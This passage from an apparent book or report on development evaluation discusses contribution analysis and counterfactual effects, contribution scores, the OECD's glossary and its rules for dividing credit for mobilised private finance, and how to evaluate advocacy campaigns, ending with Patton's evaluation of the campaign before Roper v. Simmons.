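Seven months before Mayne's paper appeared, he, Ton and five other evaluators published the more optimistic paper that uses CDC as its example. They write that commissioners ask "legitimate but unanswerable questions", often because they have to report to a parliament. An evaluator can easily reply that nobody can give an uncontested, objective figure for one actor's effect in a complex process. Ton and colleagues think this reply isn't necessarily wrong, but they propose two ways to do better.

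Bayesian updating is one way to estimate an amount, although it normally gives a degree of confidence rather than the size of an effect. An institution like CDC makes many similar decisions, so it might be able to turn a probability into an expected amount. Suppose CDC is considering twenty investments, each of which would attract $10 million of private money if it succeeded. If the evidence suggests that each has a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected total is 20 × 0.6 × $10 million = $120 million.

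This is a forecast of how much private money will arrive alongside CDC's, and some of those investors might have invested anyway. If a third of the money would have arrived without CDC, the expected counterfactual effect is $80 million. The calculation is useful for a portfolio of similar deals, but someone still has to find out what share of the money would have arrived without CDC.

Their other example is an evaluation of the Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia, which Ton and two colleagues carried out. The programme worked mostly through intermediaries. It supported businesses and other organisations that served firms in priority sectors, in the hope that the firms would improve, grow and hire people. The evaluators wanted to know how many extra jobs resulted, and used a different method for each part of the chain:

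1. The programme's monitoring data showed what it had done and which changes its staff thought most significant.
2. Case studies of the three most significant changes tested whether the service providers had improved because of the programme or would have done so anyway. The evaluators deliberately interviewed people who might be able to disprove the claim.
3. A survey of firms compared those that used the improved services with those that didn't. The users' profits had grown faster on average. The evaluators allowed for differences in commodity, region, place in the supply chain and support from other programmes, and calculated a range for the change in profits associated with the support.
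4. A model of the whole Ethiopian economy turned the low and high ends of that range into low and high estimates of new jobs. The evaluators applied the improvement only to sectors where the case studies had found a clear contribution.

The result is a range for the programme's counterfactual effect, which is more informative than saying that the programme made "a contribution". The design also shows that an evaluator can use contribution analysis and a comparison group in the same study.

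The range may still be too narrow. The survey's range reflects uncertainty from sampling, but Ton and colleagues acknowledge that the programme might also have selected better firms. Adjusting for region and commodity wouldn't remove a difference in, say, the owners' ambition. If ambitious owners were more likely both to use the services and to grow, the low and high ends would both be too high. The model of the economy has its own assumptions, and an error in any of them would affect the job figures.

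Mayne's two papers of 2019 can be reconciled because they address different questions. The one with Ton is mainly about the size of a single intervention's effect, which we can sometimes estimate by comparing firms with and without support. The later one is about how several causes rank in importance, which depends on what "important" means. In our town, Mayne could consistently accept that the training added 70 jobs and deny that its importance was 45 per cent, 70 per cent or any other figure.

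When actors are effective only in combination, nobody can put a number on one actor's share of the outcome, but it is still possible to put a number on that actor's counterfactual effect. If a deal needs both CDC and its partner, and no one else would have stepped in, CDC's counterfactual effect is the whole deal. Ton and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can quantify the size of a contribution in such cases. It would be misleading, though, to report CDC's effect without mentioning the partner.

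### Contribution scores

The evaluators also used the Ethiopian survey to calculate *contribution scores*, which combine how much something changed with how much influence the respondent thinks the intervention had on the change. Ton and other colleagues developed the idea in a 2023 article on business coaching. Nielsen and Lemire include the article in their review as offering a way to make an intervention's role in a set of causes more plausible.

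For the 2023 study, evaluators ran an online survey of managers in two programmes that supported private firms. The managers reported how their business practices had changed and what part the coaching had played. The evaluators believed they had to rely on these perceptions, and added features to the survey to help judge how reliable the answers were.

In a simplified version of such a score, managers might rate both the change and the influence of the coaching from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings and dividing by 16 gives a score from 0 to 1.

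| Firm | Change in practices | Influence of coaching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0.56 |

Asking for both ratings is better than asking only whether the coaching helped. The first manager transformed her firm mainly for other reasons, and the second learned one useful thing from his coach but little else changed. A question about satisfaction might have ranked the second manager highest. The score ranks both below the third, who reports a large change and credits much of it to the coaching.

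The evaluators concluded that the tool seemed fairly reliable for comparisons, and it helped them identify the kinds of firm and the settings in which coaching appeared to work better. This can help a programme decide whom to coach next. An average score is less informative on its own, because we don't know whether 0.4 is a good score for a programme.

The score also isn't a share, so the third firm's 0.56 doesn't mean that coaching produced 56 per cent of its improvement. The same manager might also give her new software and her new business partner 3 out of 4, and the three scores would then add up to about 1.7. Nor is the score a counterfactual effect, because the managers are guessing what would have happened without a coach, and nobody has compared them with managers who didn't have one.

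Reliable answers can still be wrong. A manager may give the same rating to two similar questions and be too generous both times because she liked her coach. This matters less when evaluators compare groups, provided everyone is equally generous. But the owners of small firms, say, may be more grateful because they could never have paid for a coach themselves. An evaluator might then conclude from the scores that coaching works better in small firms, when it may only be more welcome there.

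Contribution scores consist entirely of stakeholders' opinions, which Mayne, in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, did not consider central to a credible claim. The scores seem most useful for finding firms worth a closer look. If coached retailers score far higher than coached manufacturers, an evaluator can visit some of each, ask what the coach changed, and check the answers against the accounts. In Ethiopia, the evaluators used the scores to make a second estimate of the growth in profits, based only on supported firms, and compared it with the first. Agreement between the two would be somewhat reassuring, because the second doesn't depend on how supported firms differ from unsupported ones. But ambitious owners might both increase their profits faster and give their advisers more credit, in which case the two estimates could agree and both be too high.

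### What evaluators have given up

Evaluators who decline to give shares accept that when causes interact, an outcome has no correct percentages for better research to reveal. The statement "the training was responsible for 45 per cent of the jobs" is then not a measurement. It can follow from an agreed rule, and aid agencies have such rules for their own accounts. But the rule, rather than the evidence, determines how to divide the part of the outcome that the causes produced together.

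Evaluators who don't give shares can still report the size of an effect. With a suitable comparison, they can report that the training added 70 jobs when the loans were also available. The finding needs to mention the loans, because without them the training would have added only 20 jobs. If the effects of the two programmes simply add together, evaluators can report shares too, but this requires evidence that each programme would have had the same effect without the other.

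An evaluator can also still make comparisons, for example that the licence was a more common obstacle than the lack of credit, or that one programme added more jobs than another. Ton and colleagues expect a contribution analysis to end with statements of this kind, such as that CDC was the most important *financial* contributor to some change in a country, for a stated reason. Such a statement is useful because readers can check the reason and see from it which sense of "important" the evaluator meant.

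### Can funders do without "how much"?

The obvious objection is that leaving out shares is too easy on evaluators. Money spent on training in one town can't also buy bed nets in another, and a funder who learns only that both projects "made an important contribution" has no way to choose between them. Ranking the factors within each project doesn't help either, because the training could be the most important factor in a town where hardly anything changed.

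Funders do need quantities, but a share of the outcome is usually the wrong one. Suppose a charity pays the $200,000 for the training, and a bank pays for the loans and will keep doing so whatever the charity does. The charity could instead support a scheme elsewhere that creates one job for every $3,500.

Without the training, the town would lose 70 jobs, so the charity is paying about $2,860 for each job. The other scheme would create only 57 jobs with the same money, so the charity should keep funding the training. But if the charity had accepted a 45 per cent share of the 100 jobs, it would calculate a cost of about $4,440 per job and switch to the other scheme, resulting in 13 fewer jobs overall.

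The answer changes if the bank is about to close its loan fund. The training would then add only 20 jobs, at $10,000 each, and the charity should leave. The charity would therefore probably benefit most from finding out what the bank intends to do, which it can't learn from a share of last year's jobs. The figure of 70 is a guide to the next grant only if conditions stay similar. A second $200,000 might achieve nothing if every interested owner has already had the training.

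Some people need figures that add up. Ton and colleagues mention donors who total the results of many overlapping projects, and impact investors who pay bonuses for results. A government that funds both programmes can avoid the problem by evaluating them together and reporting 100 jobs, and Ton and colleagues recommend treating closely linked interventions this way. Two governments that each want a figure for their own parliament will have to agree on a rule for dividing the total. They can argue about whether the rule is fair or encourages cooperation, but they would be wrong to present the resulting figures as findings about who caused what.

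The objection is strongest where nobody can make a comparison, as with a single law. Contribution analysis alone then leaves the funder without an effect size, and the funder still has to decide. Its best option may be to ask several informed people for a range, write down their reasons and treat the result as a guess. Later evidence could support or weaken a guess that the training adds between 30 and 80 jobs, for example if the trainer falls ill and the loans continue, but no event in the town could show that the training's true share was 45 per cent rather than 55.

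## OECD guidance and the counting rules of aid agencies

Donor governments agree on how to define, count and evaluate aid through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC). The committee has a rule for dividing credit for one kind of result, the private investment that donors' lending brings into poorer countries. A lender that took part in a joint deal must state its share of that investment when it fills in the committee's statistical return. The committee also issues guidance for evaluators, but this doesn't require them to state anyone's share of a result.

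The OECD's evaluation guidance is not binding. Its current glossary of evaluation terms carries a notice that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD members, and the partners who drafted it agreed not to impose their own vocabulary on each other. The glossary matters because people use it to train staff and design projects and evaluations. The statistical rules have more practical force. DAC members report their aid every year under directives that the committee itself approves, most recently the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026).

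### Two glossaries, twenty-one years apart

The OECD first published its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* in 2002 to reduce confusion among agencies that worked together in several languages and often meant different things by the same word. The glossary had an entry for attribution but none for contribution, theory of change or contribution analysis, whose six steps Mayne had published only the year before.

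The 2002 entry defines attribution as the ascription of a causal link between changes and a specific intervention. A note adds that attribution represents "the extent to which observed development effects can be attributed" to the intervention or to the performance of one or more partners, taking account of other influences.

The second edition (2023) has entries for all three missing terms. Contribution is "the role or part played by an intervention, together with other interventions", in bringing about a result. Contribution analysis is a way to determine "if – and how" an intervention contributed by verifying its theory of change.

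Both definitions leave out parts of Mayne's. The entry for contribution mentions other interventions but not the rest of the causal package, such as parents' willingness to have their children vaccinated. The entry for contribution analysis omits rival explanations, so an evaluator could satisfy it by confirming each link in the theory without asking what else might have produced the result. A one-sentence glossary entry can't be expected to describe a whole method, but a commissioner who copies it into a contract will be asking for less than Mayne did.

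The OECD kept its entry for attribution and added that the definition "does not require that changes are produced solely by the intervention being evaluated". This settles the dispute over sole causes in White's favour. But the same sentence then repeats that attribution represents "the extent to which observed effects can be attributed" to an intervention or to one or more partners.

"Extent" here can mean either the size of the counterfactual effect, like the 250 vaccinations out of 400, or a share of the credit. The French text, which is also official, uses *la part*, the part or share. This wording causes little confusion for an intervention taken as a whole, because 250 is a part of 400. It is misleading when applied to one partner among several, because partners who depend on each other may have no separate parts.

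The OECD therefore added the term "contribution" and kept "attribution". An evaluator who wants to describe an intervention's role in a result and a commissioner who wants to know what percentage of the result it caused can both cite the 2023 glossary. This may be a result of drafting by compromise. A commissioner would do better to write out the question in full than to rely on either word.

The entry for the counterfactual has a smaller flaw. The OECD defines it as the situation that might prevail without the intervention, and adds "the status quo" in brackets. A reader could take this to mean the district before the vaccination campaign, and so overlook the children who would have been vaccinated by the end of the campaign even without it.

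### How the glossary treats joint work

The 2023 glossary also contains the DAC's evaluation criteria, which its evaluation network reworked between 2017 and 2019. One of them, coherence, had no entry in the 2002 glossary. It covers how well an intervention fits with what others are doing in the same place, including whether it adds value and avoids duplicating their work. An evaluator assessing coherence in the village with the new well would have reason to ask about other funders, and might find the second foundation that was ready to pay.

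The entry for mutual accountability comes closest to recommending how to report a shared outcome. Partners who are accountable to each other should report openly on progress "achieved collectively (through contributions from multiple partners)". They report the result together and describe what each of them did. The definition has no formula for dividing the result, and partners can comply without one.

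A third entry, for additionality, deals with the counterfactual. An intervention's results are additional if they go beyond what would have happened without it. They might be larger or better, come sooner, reach different people or happen in a different place.

### Dividing a private loan

The OECD has separate statistical rules for counting *mobilised private finance*, its term for private money that official lending or support has drawn into a project. Official lenders include development banks and the lending arms of donor governments. The OECD gives three principles for counting this money: accuracy (here, not counting the same money twice in totals), fairness between official lenders who share a project, and feasibility given the data.

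The method varies with the kind of finance. One kind is the *syndicated loan*, in which several lenders jointly finance one borrower. The arranger, one of these lenders, finds the others and negotiates the terms. The OECD's *Handbook on measuring and reporting on Mobilised Private Finance* (2025) considers who mobilised a private lender's $7 million in a case where an official arranger lends $10 million and a second official lender lends $5 million.

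Half of it goes to the arranger for arranging the loan. The official lenders, including the arranger, then divide the other half in proportion to what they lent. If P is the private money,

arranger's amount = 0.5 × P + (arranger's loan ÷ all official loans) × 0.5 × P

other official lender's amount = (its own loan ÷ all official loans) × 0.5 × P.

The arranger therefore reports $3.5 million plus two thirds of $3.5 million, or about $5.83 million. The second lender reports one third of $3.5 million, or about $1.17 million. Together they report $7 million, which equals the private money in the deal.

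The rule works the same way with more official lenders. In a variation in the handbook, two institutions lending $3 million and $2 million replace the second lender. They report $0.70 million and about $0.47 million, and the arranger's figure stays the same. Under its 2026 directives, the OECD still requires each lender to report the amount it mobilised and whether it was an arranger or a participant.

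If the arranger is a private bank, its own $10 million also counts as private money. The OECD then credits all the private money to the official lenders, because it assumes that neither the arranger nor the other private lender would have taken part without them. The only official lender left lent $5 million, and it reports the full $17 million.

So the same $5 million loan to the same borrower mobilises $1.17 million in the first deal and $17 million in the second, more than fourteen times as much. Some increase makes sense, because the second deal has more private money and no official partner to share the credit for it. But a private bank thought the second deal worth organising, which is some reason to suspect that the borrower could have found another lender.

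### An assumption in the place of a finding

The OECD calls causality a key condition of its method, meaning that the private investors would not have invested without the official lenders. It says it has so far limited its work to cases where "direct causality can be demonstrated". Yet for syndicated loans and guarantees, the handbook calls causality an "implicit assumption". A lender that reports a syndicated loan gives the amounts, the roles and the origin of the money, none of which is evidence of what the private lender would have done without the official lender. The list of supplementary data includes a justification of causality only for technical assistance, such as advice that helps a company find finance.

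The same committee's documents therefore use "attribution" in two senses. In the glossary for evaluators, it means ascribing a causal link, while statisticians using the handbook assume that link and use the word for dividing up the amount afterwards. A minister who reads that the OECD "attributes" $1.17 million to her country's lender could easily mistake this for an evaluator's conclusion about causation.

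In its directives, the OECD asks for a causal argument about loans and investments that donors make to support the private sector. The donor gives the type of additionality and a text demonstrating it, particularly the intended development impact. This is useful because readers can dispute the argument. But the lender is writing about its own deal and predicting its impact, not reporting results.

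### Why the arranger gets half

The OECD's draft *DAC methodologies for measuring the amounts mobilised from the private sector* (2020) explains, in a note on investment funds, why it does not divide all the credit for private finance according to how much each institution lent or invested. Doing so would be easy, but it would overlook work such as checking whether a project is sound. It would also generally underestimate the role of small institutions that take an active part in a deal but invest relatively little.

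An example in the same draft shows that the amounts institutions report can be far from proportional to what they invested. Two official institutions put $10 million and $4 million into the riskiest part of a fund, which bears losses first. A third later puts $12 million into a safer part, and a private investor then adds $8 million. The first two institutions split half of the $8 million equally, and all three divide the other half in proportion to their investments. They report about $3.54 million, $2.62 million and $1.85 million respectively. The third institution invested the most but reports the least, because the OECD assumes that taking the first losses does most to bring in private investors.

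This assumption is plausible, and so is the idea that the arranger of a loan usually matters more than a lender who signs later, but neither implies a bonus of 50 per cent in particular. The arranger in the first example would report $5.37 million with a 30 per cent bonus and $6.30 million with a 70 per cent bonus. The bonus is 50 per cent because the members agreed on that figure when they adopted the method by consensus.

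### The development banks' rule

The multilateral development banks, which many governments own together, count differently. According to the OECD, they credit all the private money to the official institution that leads the structuring of the deal, and they treat the fees it receives as evidence that it caused the investment. The OECD and the banks compared their methods in 2019 but could not agree on a common one. They agreed that the methods differ because the banks designed theirs to show shareholders what they had mobilised, while the OECD wanted an international total that would not count the same money twice.

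The table applies several rules to the loan with three official lenders, then gives their counterfactual effects under three assumptions about the private lender. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Rule or assumption | Arranger, lent 10 | Lender A, lent 3 | Lender B, lent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD rule | 5.83 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Development banks' rule | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Size of loan only | 4.67 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 7 |
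| Effect if the private lender needed all three | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Effect if it needed only the arranger | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Effect if it would have lent anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows always add up to $7 million because the rules require it. Which of the last three is true depends on the private lender, and someone would have to investigate to find out. The development banks' rule gives the correct effects if the private lender needed only the arranger. The OECD's figures match none of the three cases.

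Each rule avoids double counting only if everybody uses it. In the deal with two official lenders, an arranger following the banks' rule would claim all $7 million of the loan, and a partner following the OECD's rule would claim $1.17 million. Together they would claim $8.17 million for a $7 million loan. Some institutions, including members of the association of European development finance institutions, report under both systems, and the OECD acknowledges that the two sets of totals create confusion.

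### Claims in proportion to funding, and joint claims

The OECD's rule for guarantees is simpler because it divides the credit solely in proportion to the amount each agency guarantees. Suppose a private bank lends $4 million and two agencies promise to cover part of its loss if the borrower fails to repay. One guarantees $2.1 million and the other $0.7 million. The first reports three quarters of the loan, or $3 million, and the second reports $1 million.

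Agencies can apply the same idea to other kinds of results. If a government pays 30 per cent of the cost of a programme that connects 100,000 homes to electricity, it might claim 30,000 connections. Its parliament can add this number to claims from other programmes, provided that the other funders claim no more than the remaining 70,000. But if the government had withdrawn, the programme might have connected 70,000 homes, or 100,000 because another donor filled the gap, or none because it could not start without the full budget. The claim would be 30,000 in all three cases. It would rise if the government overpaid for its part of the work, even though the overpayment would connect no extra homes.

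The funders could instead report jointly that "the programme connected 100,000 homes, and we paid for 30 per cent of it". This is true whatever would have happened otherwise, and it is close to what the OECD means by mutual accountability. But nobody can safely add up the funders' reports. Three funders that each cite the 100,000 homes will appear to have connected 300,000 unless they all name the programme and somebody removes the duplicates. Joint reporting also does not show how many of the homes would have had electricity anyway.

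For loans, the OECD could in principle count private investment only once without dividing it into shares for each lender. It collects the total private investment in each project, partly to remove double counting, so it could list each deal under all its official lenders. The total is enough to show how much money reached a developing country, which is one of the OECD's two stated aims for the data. The OECD needs a figure for each lender only for the other aim, which is to give lenders credit for using methods that attract private money.

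### What the totals can support

For many purposes the rules work as intended. A reader can add up the amounts reported by different lenders without counting the same private loan more than once, and can compare totals from year to year. Before the common rule, each lender could choose whichever method made it look best. The OECD's *Private Finance Mobilisation Report* (2025) describes the resulting data as the most comprehensive and internationally comparable evidence on the subject, which is probably true.

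The same report also claims that the evidence sheds light on "which instruments and approaches are working". That is harder to accept, because the method assumes that guarantees brought in the private money recorded alongside them. If guarantees mobilise more than syndicated loans in these statistics, this shows only that more private money accompanied guarantees. A type of guarantee that private banks gladly accepted but never needed would look like a great success.

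Comparisons between lenders also depend on the rule. The OECD's *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026* (2026) credits the multilateral development banks with 71 per cent of the private finance mobilised in 2021–2024. Given their size, they would surely come first under any sensible rule. But the exact percentage depends partly on the 50 per cent convention as well as on what the lenders did. Where a development bank arranged a loan and a national institution joined it, a smaller bonus for arranging would shift some of the credit from the bank to the national institution.

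Outsiders can't easily check the amounts mobilised by multilateral organisations, which make up the largest part of the total. The OECD publishes figures for each activity for most aid from individual governments, but because of an agreement with the development banks, it publishes only partly aggregated figures for multilateral organisations, grouped for example by region or sector. A researcher therefore could not use the public data to pick a sample of a development bank's deals and test whether private lenders had needed the bank.

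### What lenders gain by following the rules

A lender could raise its figure by choosing the deals in which its own money is least likely to matter. It could join loans that private banks have arranged. In the handbook's example, a lender that put $5 million into such a loan was credited with $17 million. A lender could also favor countries where private investors are already active, because the rule gives the official lender the same credit whether those investors were reluctant or eager.

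Guarantees offer a similar opportunity. In another of the handbook's examples, a guarantee covers 70 per cent of a $4 million loan, and the guarantor reports the whole $4 million. It would report the same amount if it had covered only 20 per cent. This could encourage agencies to guarantee small shares of many loans. That is a good use of public money if private banks will lend with less protection, but the reported figures would be the same if the banks would have lent without a guarantee.

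A very small stake in the riskiest part of an investment fund can earn a lot of credit. In the OECD's example, suppose the two institutions in the riskiest part had invested $13 million and $1 million instead of $10 million and $4 million. The one that invested $1 million would still get half of the first $4 million of credit. Its total would be about $2.15 million, more than the $1.85 million for the institution that put $12 million into the safer part.

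The rule can also discourage cooperation. An official arranger that lends $10 million alongside a private lender's $7 million reports the full $7 million. If it invites a second official lender to add $5 million, the amount it reports falls to $5.83 million. It would report more than $7 million only if the second lender's participation raised the private loan above $8.4 million. Under the development banks' rule, the arranger would lose nothing by inviting the second lender, but the second lender would get no credit for joining.

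The existence of these incentives is not evidence that anyone acts on them. Lenders also want to be repaid, and their governments give them other goals. The risk is greater when a ministry turns the statistic into a target, because a lender can then meet the target without changing what private investors do.

Evaluators could reduce that danger by testing the assumption on a sample of deals. They could check how many of the projects that an official lender considered and turned down found private money anyway. They could also ask private lenders what they would have done, though a bank that wants public money alongside its own has a reason to say it could not have lent otherwise. The OECD could then subtract the money that would have come anyway from the lenders' combined total, and still divide the rest under its present rule.

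## Evaluating advocacy when many groups sought the same policy

Two lenders can agree on how to divide the credit for a $7 million loan, but advocates have no such sum to divide, because a parliament usually either passes a law or doesn't. If the law passes, every group that lobbied for it can report a complete success, and if it fails, none of them seems to have any success to report.

### Why a campaign is harder to evaluate than a clinic

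Unlike a food bank, which can count the people it feeds each day, an advocacy group may have little to count for years and then win everything in a week. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns to show that a result may reveal little about the work behind it. By the time Congress passed health care reform in 2010, advocates had spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and grassroots lobbying. Campaigners for a limit on carbon emissions had also worked for more than a decade, with a united front of environmental groups, support from large businesses and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck.

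An evaluator can learn more by looking at the stages before a yes-or-no result as well as the result itself. *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit et al., 2016) found that the American education groups it studied influenced which bills came before state legislatures, what the bills contained and how members voted. A group that lost the final vote may still have improved the bill. But the evaluator still has to work out who was responsible at each stage.

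Most advocacy campaigns, unlike clinics, face opponents who learn from past campaigns. Flooding Congress with phone calls was an effective way to show mass support until it became common. An early victory in one state can also alert opponents in others. A tactic's past success can therefore cause it to fail later, so lessons from advocacy go out of date faster than lessons from vaccination.

Much of the evidence is also private. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, point out that advocacy consists largely of conversations, often behind closed doors and sometimes between only two people. The participants may have reasons to overstate or understate what a conversation achieved, so the evaluator can't tell which way to correct for bias. Buffardi and colleagues also found that a small core of people often spend much of their careers on one issue, moving between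 campaign groups, ministries and funders, so an evaluator who interviews five of them may get only one or two independent accounts.

A minister may have been swayed by lobbying without admitting it, or she may have wanted the policy all along. Buffardi and colleagues observed officials who already championed a cause inviting outside groups to apply pressure that the officials could not apply themselves. Such a campaign may still have contributed to the outcome, but it would be wrong to report that it won over a minister who had invited the groups to help.

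Teles and Schmitt note that many groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind any new law. Each group may sincerely believe this, because it knows its own work in detail and its allies' work only from meetings.

Evaluators have seldom studied policy campaigns with the tools they use on other programmes. In *Evaluating advocacy*, a review for 3ie, Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) examined 56 impact evaluations of advocacy of all kinds. They found no theory-based impact evaluation of advocacy aimed at policy, as the studies were about campaigns to change how individuals or groups behave. To evaluate policy advocacy, they suggest process tracing, perhaps with Bayesian updating, as in the reworked evaluation of the Ghana health campaign.

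### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt conclude, more radically, that if luck decides many campaigns and nobody can trace the chain of causes in any one of them, funders should mostly evaluate advocates instead of campaigns. Funders would ask whether an organisation can read a political situation, understand its opponents and change course, and whether influential people listen to it.

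They compare the evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who combines official reports, trusted sources and statements known to be false into a picture that no single measure could give. A foundation's staff would read what their grantees write, follow the politics closely, and find out which groups others in the field trust. They would spread money over many organisations and strategies and expect most to fail. They would also judge the whole portfolio over the longest practical period, because a victory can be reversed. Congress passed a celebrated tax reform in 1986 that was gradually undone, while its deregulation of the airlines lasted.

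In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the British consultancy Firetail, Teles later compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. He said advocates need a bullet ready in case their moment comes, but the outcome depends mostly on luck. He added that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success."

He is probably right about single successes, but a long record of wins and losses is less informative than one might hope. Suppose a good group wins one campaign in five and a mediocre group wins one in ten. A single win favours the view that a group is good by 2 to 1. Now suppose the group has run twenty campaigns and won four, exactly what we would expect of a good one. The whole record favours that view by

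(0.2⁴ × 0.8¹⁶) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9¹⁶) ≈ 2.4 to 1,

which raises our confidence from 50 per cent to about 71. Few groups ever run twenty comparable campaigns. So funders who follow this advice will depend mainly on their judgement of an organisation's abilities, and only a little on its results.

That judgement can also be biased or mistaken. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that groups may be too harsh about rivals for the same grants and too kind about friends. They also describe how MoveOn.org, which became one of the most effective advocacy organisations in the United States, faced years of scepticism after it started in 1998 because its methods were unfamiliar. A funder who relied on MoveOn.org's reputation among established groups might well have turned it down. Programme officers can be biased too, since one who chose a grantee and befriended its staff has much the same interest as the grantee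 in judging its quality favourably.

Professional evaluators thought the essay had overlooked their work. Devlin-Foltz, who ran an advocacy evaluation programme at the Aspen Institute, agreed in a reply that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who made a change happen, but thought they could still help advocates find out along the way which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation listed a decade of tools and case studies that the essay had not cited. Lisa Ranghelli described reports covering 13 states, which followed sets of organisations over five years and checked their claims with policymakers, other groups and the press.

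Teles and Schmitt answered that one of the recommended tools let an evaluator build a logic model (a diagram much like a theory of change) by choosing freely from 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts. They said that choosing takes judgement and that it would be more honest to admit this. They also thought the new tools paid too little attention to the opposition.

The Walton Family Foundation is an American funder of education campaigns. Its staff members Holley, Carr and King argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "hard", verifiable measures suit advocacy as well as they suit services. Their example is a 2009 report on how American schools rate teachers, which the foundation had helped to fund. The US education secretary cited the report in a speech shortly after it came out, and they took this as clear and objective evidence of impact. For a later report by the same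 group, they set targets in advance for press coverage and downloads.

The citation shows that the secretary knew of the report and found it useful, but he may have already held the same opinion and wanted a fresh source for it. Downloads are even weaker evidence, and Teles calls them vanity metrics. But they can serve as hoop tests. If hardly anyone had downloaded or mentioned the report, the foundation could have learned with little effort that it should stop claiming the report swayed opinion.

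The two sides are partly answering different questions. A funder choosing whom to support for the next ten years needs to judge the organisation, and one old campaign provides little evidence for that. But to find out whether a particular campaign helped to change a particular decision, a funder has to study that decision. A large foundation had this second question in 2005.

### The final push against the juvenile death penalty

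On 1 March 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Roper v. Simmons* that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18. Christopher Simmons had murdered a woman in Missouri at 17, and the state's supreme court had overturned his death sentence in 2003.

The US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment by what it calls evolving standards of decency. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), it used that test to ban the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, partly because so many states had already done so. Campaigners against the juvenile death penalty saw that the same reasoning could work for them if enough states changed their laws. The Court "counts states, so we wanted to give them states," said one campaigner quoted in Conner and Williams's 2005 account of the campaign.

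After the Court agreed in January 2004 to hear the Simmons case, advocates invited three foundations to a planning meeting: the Open Society Institute, the JEHT Foundation and The Atlantic Philanthropies. Within the coalition, the American Bar Association's Juvenile Justice Center coordinated the groups and the legal strategy, and the Justice Project handled the press. The Juvenile Justice Center, the National Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty and Amnesty International split the states between them. The coalition also organised 16 *amicus* briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court. Signatories included the American Medical Association and 17 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize.

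Michael Patton, who feared that "contribution" might become too weak a standard, evaluated this final push for Atlantic. Patton (2008), in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, does not name the case, but the foundation's grant record, The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Ending the Juvenile Death Penalty*, shows that it paid his firm $196,000 in 2005 to assess the 2004 coalition. Patton puts the campaign's budget at over $2 million within nine months. Conner and Williams say the three foundations gave the coalition $1.55 million, so the two figures may cover different grants. On Patton's figure, the evaluation cost about a tenth as much as the campaign.

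He interviewed 45 people, some more than once, including the lawyers who had argued each side before the Court. He also reviewed hundreds of documents, including the briefs, the Court's opinions, the campaign's confidential files and more than twenty scholarly works on how the Supreme Court behaves. None of his informants knew the whole story, and he let the main ones correct his drafts. He concluded that the final push had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

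Readers can't check this against the full evidence because the advocates asked for the report to stay confidential. They had run the campaign quietly to avoid arousing opponents and wanted to do so again. Everyone involved agreed to circulate only paper copies to a small group, an arrangement Patton had never encountered in nearly forty years of practice. The secrecy may have protected the advocates less than they hoped, since Conner and Williams had already published the names of the groups and funders and an outline of the strategy.

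### Eliminating the other suspects

Patton used the *general elimination method*, which the philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven adapted from detective work. The evaluator lists everything that could have caused the outcome. Each possible cause works in a characteristic way, its *modus operandi*, and so should leave characteristic traces. The evaluator looks for those traces and rules out the causes whose traces are missing, until the best-supported explanation remains.

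Suppose a town council cancels a road, and the possible causes are a protest, a shortage of money and a legal problem. A shortage of money would show up in the budget papers, and a legal problem in a letter from the council's lawyers. If the budget papers show no shortage and the lawyers sent no letter, the protest is the only possible cause left.

An evaluation that compares rival explanations for a policy change may omit the actual cause. Several groups may also have brought about the change together, so proving that one contributed doesn't rule out the others.

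Patton describes two main alternatives to the campaign as explanations for the justices' decision. One was that the justices decided entirely on the law and their existing views. The other was that outside influences mattered, but others mattered more than the final push. He judged that the balance of evidence supported neither.

Youth Today, an American newspaper for people who work with young people, reported at the time that the votes of seven of the nine justices looked settled before the campaign. Four had written in 2002 that executing juveniles was "a relic of the past", and three had opposed the *Atkins* ruling. The result depended on Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, and Kennedy cast the deciding vote and wrote the opinion. Existing views therefore seem to explain most of the justices' votes, and the claim that the campaign changed the outcome depends on whether it influenced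 Kennedy.

It is also doubtful whether a decision made purely on the law is a rival explanation. Under the standards-of-decency test, the number of states with a ban is part of the law, so if the campaign persuaded two more states to pass one, it could have influenced even a justice who considered only the law. Rejecting this explanation therefore does little to support the campaign's claim, and accepting it would have done little to weaken that claim.

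A more serious rival explanation is that Kennedy would have voted the same way based on the material that already existed. Each of the three main grounds for his opinion had a history before January 2004.

| Ground in the opinion | What existed before the final push | What came during it |
|---|---|---|
| More states had banned the practice | Five states had changed since 1989 | Wyoming and South Dakota passed bans in March 2004 |
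| Adolescents are less responsible than adults | Research on the adolescent brain, and policy statements by medical societies from 2000 | A coordinated brief from medical and scientific organisations |
| The rest of the world had rejected it | Almost every other country had a ban | Briefs citing foreign law and human rights standards |

Other trends also began earlier. Fagan, who studied the juvenile death penalty at Columbia University, cites a poll from May 2002 in which 69 per cent of Americans opposed executing juveniles. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Research Shows Significant Decline in Death Sentences for Juveniles* summarises his research with Valerie West, which found that courts had been sentencing fewer juveniles to death since 1999, even after allowing for the murder rate and for death sentences on adults.

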